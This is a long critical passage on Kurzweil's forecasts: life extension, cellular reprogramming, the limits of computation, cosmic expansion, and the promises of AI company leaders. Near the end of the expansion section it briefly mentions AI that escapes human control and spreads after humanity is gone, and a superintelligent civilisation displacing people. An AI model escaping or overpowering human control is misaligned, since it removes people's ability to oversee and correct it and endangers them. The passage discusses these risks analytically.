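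Repair doesn't have to be perfect to work. De Grey argued that if the first treatments added 30 per cent to healthy lifespan, the people who received them would gain about 20 years, and researchers could use that time to develop better treatments. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that the second set arrives on time and works on whatever damage the first set left behind.

In 2005 MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and a foundation that de Grey had helped to start offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that the plan was so wrong that it was "unworthy of learned debate". Five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter, decided in 2006 that nobody had done so, though the magazine still paid half the money to Preston Estep and his colleagues for the best entry. The judges didn't endorse de Grey's ideas either, and considered them untested. De Grey had a very easy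 standard to meet, since an idea can deserve debate and still be unlikely to work.

De Grey also set a harder test, "robust mouse rejuvenation", which he thought researchers had a high probability of achieving within ten years, given about $100 million a year. It required taking healthy mice two-thirds of the way through a normal life and tripling the time they had left. A mouse that would usually die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. Nobody had managed this by 2014, but research on the plan never had anything like $100 million a year, so de Grey can say the condition for his forecast was never met.

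He was more cautious about treatments for people, and in 2004 thought effective ones were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. His even odds for the mid-to-late 2030s still make him more optimistic than the geneticist George Church, who has suggested 2050, according to Switzer.

### Cells with their clocks turned back

The newest hope is cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes turns an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its identity as a skin or liver cell, which would be disastrous inside a body. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on some of these genes for a limited time, hoping to restore a younger pattern of gene activity without erasing that identity.

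*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, lists this method among several that have extended the lives of animals. In one experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio roughly doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice, giving them about ten extra weeks.

The first human trial began in 2026 and tests whether the method can restore damaged cells of the optic nerve. It is mainly a safety study, according to Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο απ' όσο*. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and doctors can watch it closely, but treating the whole body would be far more difficult. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, an article co-written by a cancer biologist, doubts that reprogramming could hold back ageing without serious side effects, since too little would achieve nothing and too much could cause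 tumours.

Older approaches have produced small effects in people. Volunteers in the CALERIE trial ate less for two years, and one DNA-based measure of their rate of ageing slowed by 2 to 3 per cent. Two other measures showed no significant improvement. If ageing itself slowed by 3 per cent, a person would age about 11 days less each year. Newsbomb adds that nobody has shown that metformin or rapamycin, the two best-known candidate drugs, lengthens the lives of healthy people.

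### Hours instead of years

Kurzweil expects AI to make these past results irrelevant. According to Ynetnews, he thinks AI will search millions of possible treatments and simulate their effects, so that medicine begins to improve as fast as computing does. The heads of several AI companies have made similar claims. Kurzweil forecasts that by the end of the 2020s, simulators will take hours to produce some of the key evidence on safety and effectiveness that clinical trials take years to produce.

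AI has broken enough trends in mathematics and software that past trends in life expectancy alone don't justify dismissing this forecast. But cheaper information hasn't been enough so far to extend life that quickly. In 2006 Kurzweil argued that biology was becoming an information technology, and cited the falling price of reading DNA as evidence. He was right about the price, which has fallen from about $100 million per human genome in 2001 to less than $1,000 now. Over the same period, life expectancy at 65 in the United States rose by less than two years.

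Another example from the same article shows why. He praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol and had done well in mid-sized trials. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped the final trial, which had about 15,000 patients, because 82 people taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The drug raised good cholesterol as intended, but it also raised blood pressure. A simulator can predict such an effect only if its builders have included the biology that causes it, and they need results from real patients to find out what they have left out.

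How long a trial must last depends on how well the treatment works. In a trial with two equal groups, researchers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of evidence need to observe about this many deaths:

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln h)²

Here h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A trial would need to record about 4,200 deaths to detect a treatment that cut death rates by 8.3 per cent, enough to offset one year of ageing. Since roughly 1 per cent of 60-year-olds die each year, that means following more than 80,000 people for about five years. If the treatment halved death rates, 65 deaths would be enough, and a trial of 3,000 people could detect the effect in about three years.

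If a treatment greatly extended life, doctors could quickly see that fewer patients were dying. Olshansky, who told Popular Mechanics in November 2026 that he calls escape velocity "voodoo demography", is right that confirming a promised 20 extra years could take decades.

The time needed to test drugs still makes Kurzweil's date unlikely. Human testing of a new drug usually takes six years or more, and about nine in ten drugs that enter it fail. A treatment that began its first trial today would reach ordinary patients in about 2032 if everything went well. For Kurzweil to be right, a treatment that greatly reduces deaths from ageing would already have to be in human trials, with improved versions close behind, but the only reprogramming trial under way is on the optic nerve. Volunteers might benefit before a drug is approved, but nobody would yet know whether they had reached escape velocity.

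### Salvation just in time

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose such dates because they want to live to see the technology. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading. She found that each had predicted it would arrive at about the time they turned 70. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, turned this observation into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

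At 65, Kurzweil was taking more than 150 pills and supplements a day to stay alive until life-extension technology arrived. "I'm right on the cusp," he said. In 2009 he had predicted that by 2024 medicine would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, which Becker says does not seem to have happened.

But Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found little support for the law when they tested it on forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI*. They collected 95 predictions with dates and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of those (22 per cent) fell within five years either side of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been scattered evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would have fallen in the same window.

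They found more support for a different pattern, in which AI is always about twenty years away. A third of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The test covered only AI, so it can't rule out wishful timing in forecasts of life extension, where the forecaster has more at stake.

Kurzweil's own dates only partly fit the law. In 2001 an average American man of his age could expect to live until about 2027, about sixteen years after the date he gave for escape velocity. By 2013 that margin had shrunk to about three years, and it is about four today. The smaller margin is less suspicious than it looks, because anyone who keeps postponing a forecast will eventually push it close to the end of his life, whatever his reasons.

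Even a proven motive wouldn't refute the forecast. A cancer patient's hope that a new drug will work has no effect on whether it does. But a motive can make someone less careful about evidence, which matters most where other people have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. Anyone can check Kurzweil's figures for life expectancy. His belief that simulators will replace years of trials by about 2030 is harder to check, so his hopes are a good reason for caution there. The same caution applies to Olshansky, who has defended a limit to life expectancy since 1990. At least the timing of his bet with Austad isn't wishful, because the bet runs until 2150 and neither man expects to live that long.

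## Filling the universe with intelligence

Kurzweil expects intelligence to use up the spare matter of the solar system and begin spreading to other stars in the twenty-second century. The bet between Austad and Olshansky will be settled in the same century, in 2150.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information. Atoms came first, then DNA, brains and technology. The fifth epoch begins with the Singularity, and in it people merge with their machines. In the sixth, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence rearranges matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows, and spreads from Earth until the "dumb" matter of the universe has become intelligent too.

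He writes in the book that this could happen as early as about the end of the twenty-second century if the speed of light can be circumvented, and much later if it can't. *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002) had given a slightly slower timetable. It says computing can grow inward, by using smaller parts, or outward, by using more matter. Kurzweil expects inward growth to meet resistance somewhere below the scale of atoms, so that computing then grows outward. He forecasts that it will saturate the solar system in the twenty-second century and begin expanding beyond it within 200 years, at close to the speed of light.

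He thinks intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years if there is a way around that speed limit, such as wormholes (hypothetical shortcuts through space). He says computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold per decade, so in thirty decades it grows by a factor of 10^90, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits. This compares a growth factor with an amount, leaving out the amount we started with. People had already stored more than 10^21 bits by 2007, so at Kurzweil's rate the total would reach 10^90 in about 230 years.

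That slip makes his date too cautious, but distance is a far bigger problem. The edge of the observable universe is about 46 billion light years away, and getting there in 300 years would mean averaging more than 150 million times the speed of light. Kurzweil calls this part a conjecture. He adds that a sufficiently intelligent civilisation will find any short cut that exists, which may be true but doesn't show that there is one.

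He also predicts that intelligence will "trump cosmology". In his first, modest example, he expected people to be able to deflect the next large asteroid on course for Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, so he was right to take the idea seriously.

### Dyson, Tipler and Moravec

Other scientists had imagined a cosmic future for intelligence before Kurzweil did. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He proposed that living things could think more and more slowly as their surroundings got colder, and hibernate between periods of thought, so that a finite store of energy would be enough for infinitely many thoughts.

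Twenty years later, astronomers had found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that this makes life's long-term prospects particularly poor. They saw one remaining hope in computing that gives off almost no heat, but a mind with a finite memory must sometimes erase information, which always releases heat. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument still works if life runs on analogue rather than digital computers.

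In books published in 1986 and 1994, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that intelligence would spread throughout the universe and then steer its final collapse, which would supply enough energy for infinite computation and for resurrecting everyone who had ever lived. The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating made such a collapse unlikely.

Kurzweil's sixth epoch most closely resembles the future that the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined in *Mind Children* (1988), in which a civilisation spreads outward from the Sun and turns lifeless matter into mind. Kurzweil added the law of accelerating returns as a reason to expect this within a few centuries.

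### The empty sky

If intelligence fills its surroundings within a few centuries of inventing computers, another civilisation should have done it already. Kurzweil used to accept the common view that the universe contains many technological civilisations, but he changed his mind in the 2001 essay. If there were millions of them, some would have started millions or billions of years before humans and had ample time to spread, yet nobody sees any sign of them. He concludes that they probably don't exist, and that humanity, "with its Dodge pick up trucks, fried chicken fast food, and ethnic cleansings", is in the lead.

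Kurzweil considers the possibility that older civilisations are hiding, and makes the good reply that millions of them would all have had to make the same choice. His reply is weaker on the possibility that they are too far away for their light to have reached Earth. He says the search for alien signals will still fail, but such civilisations would be ahead of humanity, so his conclusion that humanity leads doesn't follow.

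He also appeals to the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits observers. He argues that if another civilisation were more advanced than ours, humans wouldn't be here to notice. This holds only if an older civilisation would have overrun the Earth or prevented humans from evolving, and a distant one would have done neither.

More seriously, the argument takes the forecast as a premise. Suppose someone gives even odds that older civilisations exist within reach and, independently, even odds that advanced civilisations expand. That makes four combinations, each with a 25 per cent chance. The empty sky rules out the one in which older civilisations exist and expand. Humanity has no older neighbours in two of the remaining three, so the chance of that rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Advanced civilisations expand in only one of the three,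 so the chance of that falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Kurzweil accepts that the empty sky makes older neighbours less likely, but overlooks that it also makes expansion less likely.

The empty sky is weaker evidence against expansion for anyone who already thought intelligent life was rare. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord took account of how little anyone knows about the origin of life, and put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent. If someone initially gives a 50 per cent chance that civilisations expand, the empty sky lowers it to 46 per cent using the 85 per cent estimate, and to 28 per cent using the 39 per cent estimate.

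### The most that matter can compute

Physicists can calculate where inward growth has to end. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. The limit is:

operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

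E is the computer's energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's E = mc², so the limit for a one-kilogram computer is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd calculates that such a computer could hold about 10^31 bits if its volume were one litre.

A kilogram of today's AI hardware performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. That is about 119 doublings short of Lloyd's limit, or 119 years at one doubling a year. To reach the limit, engineers would have to use the computer's entire mass as energy and control every bit of it at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd sees no guarantee that anyone will ever do this, and he calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

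Outward growth has a limit too. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into energy and beam it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal sent now from a galaxy more than about 14 billion light years away will never reach us. The machines must travel out before the energy can travel back, so the civilisation can harvest matter only out to half that distance, which encloses an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches and weakens the returning light. The civilisation therefore collects about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, 1/64 of the energy in the matter within the full 14 billion light years.

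Processing a bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature, and an accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the whole of the future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, whatever the technology.

Their 600 years matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 can process about 10^30 bits a year, and counting from that capacity leaves about 450 years. The bound also assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. In 2025 a large galaxy survey called DESI reported hints that dark energy is weakening, which could relax the limit if they hold up.

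### Fifty-eight doublings

The speed of light would interrupt Kurzweil's exponential growth long before either of those limits. The Milky Way has about 3 × 10^17 times the mass of the Earth, so a civilisation that started with the Earth's mass in computers and doubled it every year would need the whole galaxy after 58 years. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and in 58 years even a signal travelling at the speed of light would reach only about 3,000 of its roughly 250 billion stars.

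The problem arises earlier, because eighteen doublings use up everything in the solar system, including the Sun. The nineteenth requires another star, and the nearest is more than four light years away.

A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, can reach this volume after t years:

volume = (4/3) × π × (c × t)³

The volume grows as the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Doubling the volume means multiplying the radius by the cube root of two, or about 1.26, which takes another 26 per cent of the time already elapsed. After 100 years of expansion the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it eventually overtakes the growth in volume, whatever its rate and whatever the speed of the ships.

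Bess compares this kind of growth to the chain reaction in an atomic bomb, which doubles until it has consumed the uranium or blown it apart. Kurzweil could answer that he never promised exponential growth between the stars, since he says the spread will be slow if the speed of light limits it. That is a fair defence of the sixth epoch, but it means the law of accelerating returns can't be used to date it, because once the solar system is full and matter computes as well as it can, the pace of expansion depends on the distance to be travelled.

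The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but that turning even one planet into the best possible computer would change the world enormously. The universe waking up, which Kurzweil describes as a triumph, would be a disaster for people who don't join in. In Hutter's account, they would compete for matter with an expanding civilisation far more intelligent than they are. Their only option would probably be to flee, until it expanded too fast for them to escape.

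### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation could reach other galaxies, and they state their assumptions. They use exploratory engineering, a method associated with Drexler, which looks for designs that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. The rest depends on two general assumptions, that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and that they will be able to automate any task that anyone can perform.

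The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, turn the material into more solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. The new collectors power more mining, and Mercury is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors then power electromagnetic launchers that fire probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from the rock it lands on.

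| Braking rocket | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times show how long the collectors would have to run if they did nothing else. The journeys themselves would take millions or billions of years.

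Nobody has tested the most important assumption, that a replicator can be built. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large structure that makes more acorns, so small replicators are clearly possible. But an acorn needs soil, air and water, and nobody has built a machine of any size that copies itself from bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper figure for the replicator's mass, 500 tonnes, comes from a 1980 design that nobody has built either. The AI a replicator needs looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2013. Nobody knows whether any machine would still work after a billion years in space.

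Armstrong and Sandberg themselves identify rocket efficiency and dust as weak points. Halving the efficiency of the fission rocket would make each probe about 300 times heavier, because the rocket has to carry extra fuel to slow down the fuel it will burn later. Even so, the launches would use less than a week's worth of sunlight.

Dust could do more harm. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes would have to set out for a distant galaxy for one to arrive. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much large dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. The same increase would affect slower probes far less, raising the number needed per galaxy from two to at most about a thousand.

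Armstrong and Sandberg want to show that intergalactic travel is feasible, not that events are likely to follow this plan. Its feasibility makes the lack of any sign of aliens more puzzling. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If humanity has no older neighbours, intelligent life must be so rare that none of those galaxies produced an older civilisation.

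### Purpose, prophecy and profit

Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. In the 2001 essay he says that the purpose of life is to evolve, and that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, and so towards what people have called God, though it never quite gets there. According to Fisher and Severini, he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

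Biologists don't find such a direction in evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular place. Bacteria have done well for more than three billion years without brains, and many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had. Kurzweil's chart of milestones seems to show a direction largely because it follows the ancestors of humans.

Several writers have compared Kurzweil's forecasts with religion. Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist raised as an evangelical Christian, links them to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected evolution to bring all minds together at an "Omega Point". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian prophecies, which also promise a perfected world and new bodies for the faithful. The philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization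 Commission* (2011), places Kurzweil in a long line of people who hoped science would defeat death.

Bess compares Kurzweil's universe to an acorn that is bound to become an oak, and objects on philosophical grounds that nobody could verify or refute such a story without standing outside history to see how it ends. This goes slightly too far, because evidence can count against such stories. Tipler's version required the universe to collapse, and astronomers found evidence against that. Kurzweil's version would be less plausible if astronomers discovered a civilisation a million years older than ours that had not spread through space.

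A resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. Many religions have stories of a great flood, but that doesn't discredit hydrologists' flood forecasts. The resemblance does help explain why a forecast might attract believers before there is much evidence for it, which is a reason to check the evidence more carefully.

Kurzweil replies that words such as "destiny" describe where the trends lead and are "not the basis for these predictions". He bases the predictions on economics, because companies that make slightly more intelligent products earn more money. This is a good answer for the near future, and AI companies have behaved much as he said they would.

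The profit motive doesn't explain the sixth epoch, in which intelligence spreads through the universe. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a dollar that arrives in a thousand years is worth less than a trillionth of a dollar today, and a probe sent to another galaxy would take far longer than that to return a profit. Beings who live for millions of years might be more patient, but then the expansion would depend on their patience rather than on profit. Kurzweil's only other explanation for this stage is that intelligence by its nature seeks wider horizons, which appeals to destiny instead of giving an argument.

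Armstrong and Sandberg suggest several motives for expanding into space. Some groups might want to spread life or their faith, others might want to escape from a government, and governments might send probes to stop them. A civilisation might also expand to survive a disaster at home, or to keep rivals from taking the galaxies first. Expansion is fairly plausible because only one group would have to act on one of these motives. But the same reasoning applies to every older civilisation, which again raises the question of why we see no sign of them.

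### Possible, likely and certain

Whether intelligence can spread between the stars is a respectable scientific question. *Interstellar Travel and Post-Humans*, an astronomer's essay on BBVA OpenMind, treats a future beyond Earth as a serious subject and points out that the Sun has about six billion years left, more time than it has already existed. A reply in the forum discussion *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* gives a practical reason to find out whether people can settle space, which is that arguments for the enormous value of the far future usually assume they can.

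Intelligence could probably expand slowly through space, since this breaks no known law of physics and nature already contains small replicators. But it probably could not fill the whole universe, because most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for anything launched today to reach. Even at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe could reach only about 2 per cent of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

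The likelihood of expansion also depends on whether civilisation survives, whether anyone builds the replicators and whether anyone wants to send them. Armstrong and Sandberg give reasons to expect that someone will want to send them, but neither they nor Kurzweil estimates the chance that all three conditions will be met. Someone could reasonably put that chance above 50% or far below it.

Kurzweil goes further and says that it will happen. The speed of light may decide whether the spread is quick or slow, he writes, but "in any event" intelligence will transform the matter of the universe. Yet on the same page of the 2005 book he warns about people's power to destroy, and concludes from this that the Singularity's "full story has not yet been written". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects within the next century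 at one in six. On that estimate, the chance that human civilisation fills even part of the universe is at most about 83 per cent, and allowing for dust, replicators or a lack of interest would lower it further. More than half of Ord's estimate comes from AI that escapes human control, and such an AI might still spread through the galaxy after people were gone.

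## The promises of AI company leaders since 2024

When the Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book, a small group passionately supported its forecasts and a much larger group mocked them. Quiggin reprinted the review in October in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he noticed that Kurzweil had anticipated nearly all the recent claims about AI that Quiggin had been reading. Most of those claims now come from people who run or work for AI companies.

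Investors are acting on these promises. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American data centres will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6 per cent of US output a year, a larger share than the country spent on its canals or railways.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the most detailed of these forecasts, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. The essay takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, as does Becker's chapter on Kurzweil.

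Amodei begins by defining "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

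He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, because thinking harder can't speed up some things. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict, and nothing travels faster than light. Laws and habits also restrict what people will accept.

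Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help in each field. He thinks biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

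This argument is better than extending a curve because it identifies what holds progress back, but it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity because it worked, and nobody lists the ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s and led nowhere.

Slow experiments also make a tenfold gain harder to reach. Suppose AI does the thinking in a project 100 times as fast, while the experiments take as long as before. A project that now spends half its time on experiments would finish only about twice as fast. To finish ten times as fast, experiments could take up no more than 9 per cent of the project's present time. Amodei answers that most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once. That would produce more discoveries a year even if each took as long as it does now, but it would need many more laboratories, animals and volunteers,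 unless AI designed experiments that each revealed more.

Some of his medical forecasts require more than the century of progress he promises. He thinks AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, and points out that death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100. A 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years.

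Amodei returns to Kurzweil's method when he forecasts human lifespan. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so he considers a second doubling, to 150, to be "on trend". He accepts that the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, but argues in a footnote that smooth trends in complicated things tend to continue even when their causes change. This is Kurzweil's argument about cascading S-curves, and it is weak here because the gain from preventing childhood deaths can't be repeated.

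Otherwise his approach differs from Kurzweil's in two important ways. He leaves mind uploading out of the period he discusses because he thinks it is possible but too difficult. He also counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI rather than from a calendar date. If it arrived in 2026, the results would be due between 2031 and 2036. Today's AI meets only part of his definition. For example, it proves famous theorems, but people still guide much of its work. Until people agree that powerful AI exists, nobody can say that the forecast has failed.

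### "Possible", "maybe" and "likely"

Sam Altman of OpenAI has made shorter and vaguer forecasts. In a September 2024 post quoted by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, he wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, superintelligence could arrive between 2030 and 2038.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is closer to Kurzweil. He writes that "the takeoff has started", and in passages quoted by TechRadar he describes a long climb of exponential progress in which "the merge happens slowly". He gives no date for the singularity, but he correctly expected AI capable of new insights in 2026 and thought useful robots might follow in 2027. According to Xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity*, the good outcome depends on first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to reliably do what people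 intend, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

The first condition is demanding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when it won't be without much more work. By July 2026, when Altman declared that the singularity was under way, he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer this was the first time in more than a decade that he had thought about "what is the next thing".

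Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the boldest medical promise. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He has had more practical success than the others, having shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins.

By a rough estimate, his forecast would require regulators to approve new drugs about fourteen times as fast as they do now. Doctors know of about 7,000 rare diseases, most of them without an approved treatment. One new drug for each within ten years would take about 700 approvals a year, and the US Food and Drug Administration now approves about 50. The required increase is larger than the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects, and many of the new drugs would treat a disease without curing it.

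| Forecaster | What he forecast | When it is due | How sure he sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2038 | "possible" |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biological progress | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | "my guess" |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | The end of disease | About 2035 | "maybe" |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI with new insights | 2026 | "likely" |
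| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | "may" |

Unlike Kurzweil, these men mostly avoid saying that things "will" happen. But none of them attaches a probability to his forecast, so nobody can test their calibration. Other people also tend to drop the hedges when they repeat the forecasts. In February 2026 Amodei said that AI could push economic growth to roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year. By October, The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) had reported him as predicting that American growth "will rise" to that level.

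### From a cure to a healthy country

Even if Amodei and Hassabis are right about medicine, people everywhere would not necessarily be healthy, let alone free or prosperous. Becker objects that Silicon Valley treats political problems as if they were computing problems when it imagines utopias. The persistence of measles supports his objection. A vaccine has existed since 1963, but the disease still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, mainly because many children are never vaccinated.

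Amodei accepts much of this. He is most confident about biology and less confident about economic development, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than biological problems are. He points out that governments and charities eradicated smallpox, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy over dictatorship, since it also helps with propaganda and surveillance.

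His numbers get less careful as his confidence falls. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, and says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's income per person is about $13,000, so only the top of his range comes close, and population growth would delay it further.

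The economist Daron Acemoglu responds to the idea of AI that serves human objectives by asking, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The question matters because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still leave most people worse off. In the same passage, reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu adds that the wealth and political influence of AI leaders have grown enormously.

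Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, distrust the idea of a utopia built with AI. In a 2024 paper, they trace it through transhumanism and six related movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres see the resulting outlook as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism, with little science behind it.

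The history is a reason to look closely at proposals such as embryo screening, which Amodei hopes will prevent much mental illness, but it doesn't show whether AI will cure cancer. Amodei expects public debate over screening and does not suggest forcing anyone to use it.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against a list of what it is supposed to do, and nobody can write that list for a system that is supposed to do everything. They prefer AI built for defined tasks. AlphaFold, still the best-known success of AI in biology, shows what such systems can achieve. Amodei cites it as evidence for his own forecast but acknowledges that it is a narrow tool.

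### Forty years to rewire a factory

Even a technology that everyone wants takes time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners at first just replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

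Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Most had used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, which is also where Amodei and Hassabis promise the most.

Electricity was also "normal" in this sense, so the word does not mean unimportant. Still, the comparison may understate how quickly AI is spreading. Offices can run AI on the computers they already have, without rebuilding, and AI can help with its own installation. Software engineers have adopted it very quickly. Amodei also replies that medicine is unusual because doctors generally do use a drug once it is approved. He blames much of the delay in trials on drugs that barely work, and notes that regulators approved the Covid vaccines in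 nine months.

The vaccines are a good example of fast development, but the conditions were unusual. Governments had promised to buy them in advance, and so many people were catching the disease that trials produced results within months. Trials of treatments for ageing and Alzheimer's disease would probably take longer, because both develop over decades.

### Growth of 10 per cent

A technology that transforms society should change what the economy produces, so economists can test part of this argument. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend considering how rich people will be by a given date before choosing a growth rate. An economy growing at its usual 2 per cent a year is 35 per cent larger after fifteen years. At Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent, it is four to eight times as large. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested 30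 per cent or more, which would make it about 50 times as large.

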